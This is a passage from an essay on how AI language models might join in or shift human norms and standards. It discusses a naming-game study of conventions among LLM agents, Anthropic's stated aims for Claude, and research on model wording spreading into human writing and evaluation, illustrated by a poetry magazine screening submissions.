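A rival view holds that people and machines can work together in one practice although they differ in kind, a situation philosophers call "deep agential diversity". On this view, AI systems resemble working animals. A guide dog works skillfully and reliably among people, following rules that it has no part in making and whose point it doesn't understand. People can ask whether a rule is good and change it together, so they alone make the rules and are responsible for what the machines do. Children are a poor comparison, on this view, because they will grow up to help make the rules.

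The view is right that partners in a practice don't need equal capacities. But it describes systems of GPT-3's generation, and its comparison with dogs fits current models poorly. A current language model can easily produce an objection to a magazine's guidelines, which a guide dog can't do, and the objection may be sound whether or not the model reflects on rules as people do. The editors could therefore take suggestions from the model, as a parliament takes drafts from clerks who have no vote, and still decide for themselves which to adopt and answer for the decision.

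At least one developer has published an aim of this kind. In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theory, and wants Claude to have good habits and to weigh considerations sensibly in live situations. It accepts that Claude may reach novel conclusions when inquiring into ethics, but wants it to behave conventionally by default. If Claude ever comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. These stated aims are not evidence that Anthropic's training achieves them.

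### Conventions among models

Groups of models can also settle on shared ways of behaving without anyone telling them which to adopt. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched, lost points if they did not, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

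The groups still came to agree on a single name. This can happen because each match makes a name a safer choice for the next round. If four of an agent's last five partners chose M, M is its best choice, and choosing it makes M a better choice for its next partner too. The groups also developed biases towards particular names even when the individual agents had shown none. When the researchers added agents that always used a different name, the whole group switched to it once those agents formed a large enough minority.

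*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) draws on two accounts that help to decide whether such a convention is a norm. For the philosopher David Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people keep up because they expect one another to conform. For Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm also requires people to believe that others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

The naming game fits Lewis's account fairly well, if we can speak of a model's expectations, but it doesn't fit Bicchieri's. When two agents chose different names, both lost the same number of points, regardless of which one had broken the convention, and neither could object to the other's choice. Researchers could test for something closer to a norm by letting a third agent, with nothing to gain, give up its own points to penalise whichever agent used the unusual name.

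The convention also changed in a different way from Dickinson's reputation. The committed minority won by repetition and could give no reason for its choice, because any letter would have worked equally well. Repetition surely helped Dickinson's admirers too, but they could also point to things in the poems that Aldrich had missed.

### Changing standards from outside

A model doesn't have to belong to a practice to affect its standards. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a process they call recursive semantic normalization. People adopt wording and distinctions from model outputs, institutions keep some of them, and these become part of the language that later writers, and perhaps later models, learn from. The models have no authority in this process, because their outputs have no effect unless people adopt them, but people increasingly choose from among model outputs.

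Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a model's wording has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and official documents prescribe it. In one of their examples, teachers adopt a model's phrases for giving feedback, reuse them in other classes and write them into the marking criteria. All three signs can appear without anyone knowing that the wording came from a machine.

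They argue that the effects could be large for two reasons. Many people use the same few models, so their choices can lean in the same direction even if they never consult one another. Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose that each year machine-derived wording replaced 5% of the older wording still in use in a field, and that none of the new wording was later dropped. After ten years it would make up about 40% of the field's wording (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although people might not have noticed much change in any single year.

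The evidence so far mostly shows that language models' wording circulates widely. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that writers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They also cite a preprint reporting that words typical of models have become more common in unscripted speech. But reviewers who adopt this wording may still recommend the same papers as before.

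Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge this gap and call their paper conceptual. They find only experiments, usually limited to single sessions, on changes in how people frame issues. In one of these, by Doshi and Hauser, raters judged individual stories more creative when writers had access to a model's ideas, but the stories were also more alike. Liapis and Panagopoulos find no evidence yet of changes in the concepts people use. People also resist such influence, as when the use of "delve" in research abstracts fell markedly after it became known as a typical ChatGPT word.

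To show that models had changed a standard, researchers would need to know how it would have developed without them. Every year, they could ask editors at magazines that use a model and editors at magazines that don't to judge the same unfamiliar poems without a model's help. If the two groups' judgments began to diverge only after some of the magazines adopted a model, the model would be a likely cause.

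The loss of variety matters even if everything the models produce is accurate. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that communities need different perspectives from which to criticise their accepted views. If those perspectives disappear, people may become worse at revising a practice's standards while they continue to apply them well.

A model could have this effect on a magazine just by sorting submissions. Suppose the editors had used the model trained on verdicts from 1892 to screen poems, and it had passed on the 50 it rated highest in every 1,000 and discarded the rest. A poem like Dickinson's would probably have been discarded, and the editors could not have changed their minds about a poem they never saw. They could reduce this risk by also reading a few of the discarded poems each month, chosen at random.
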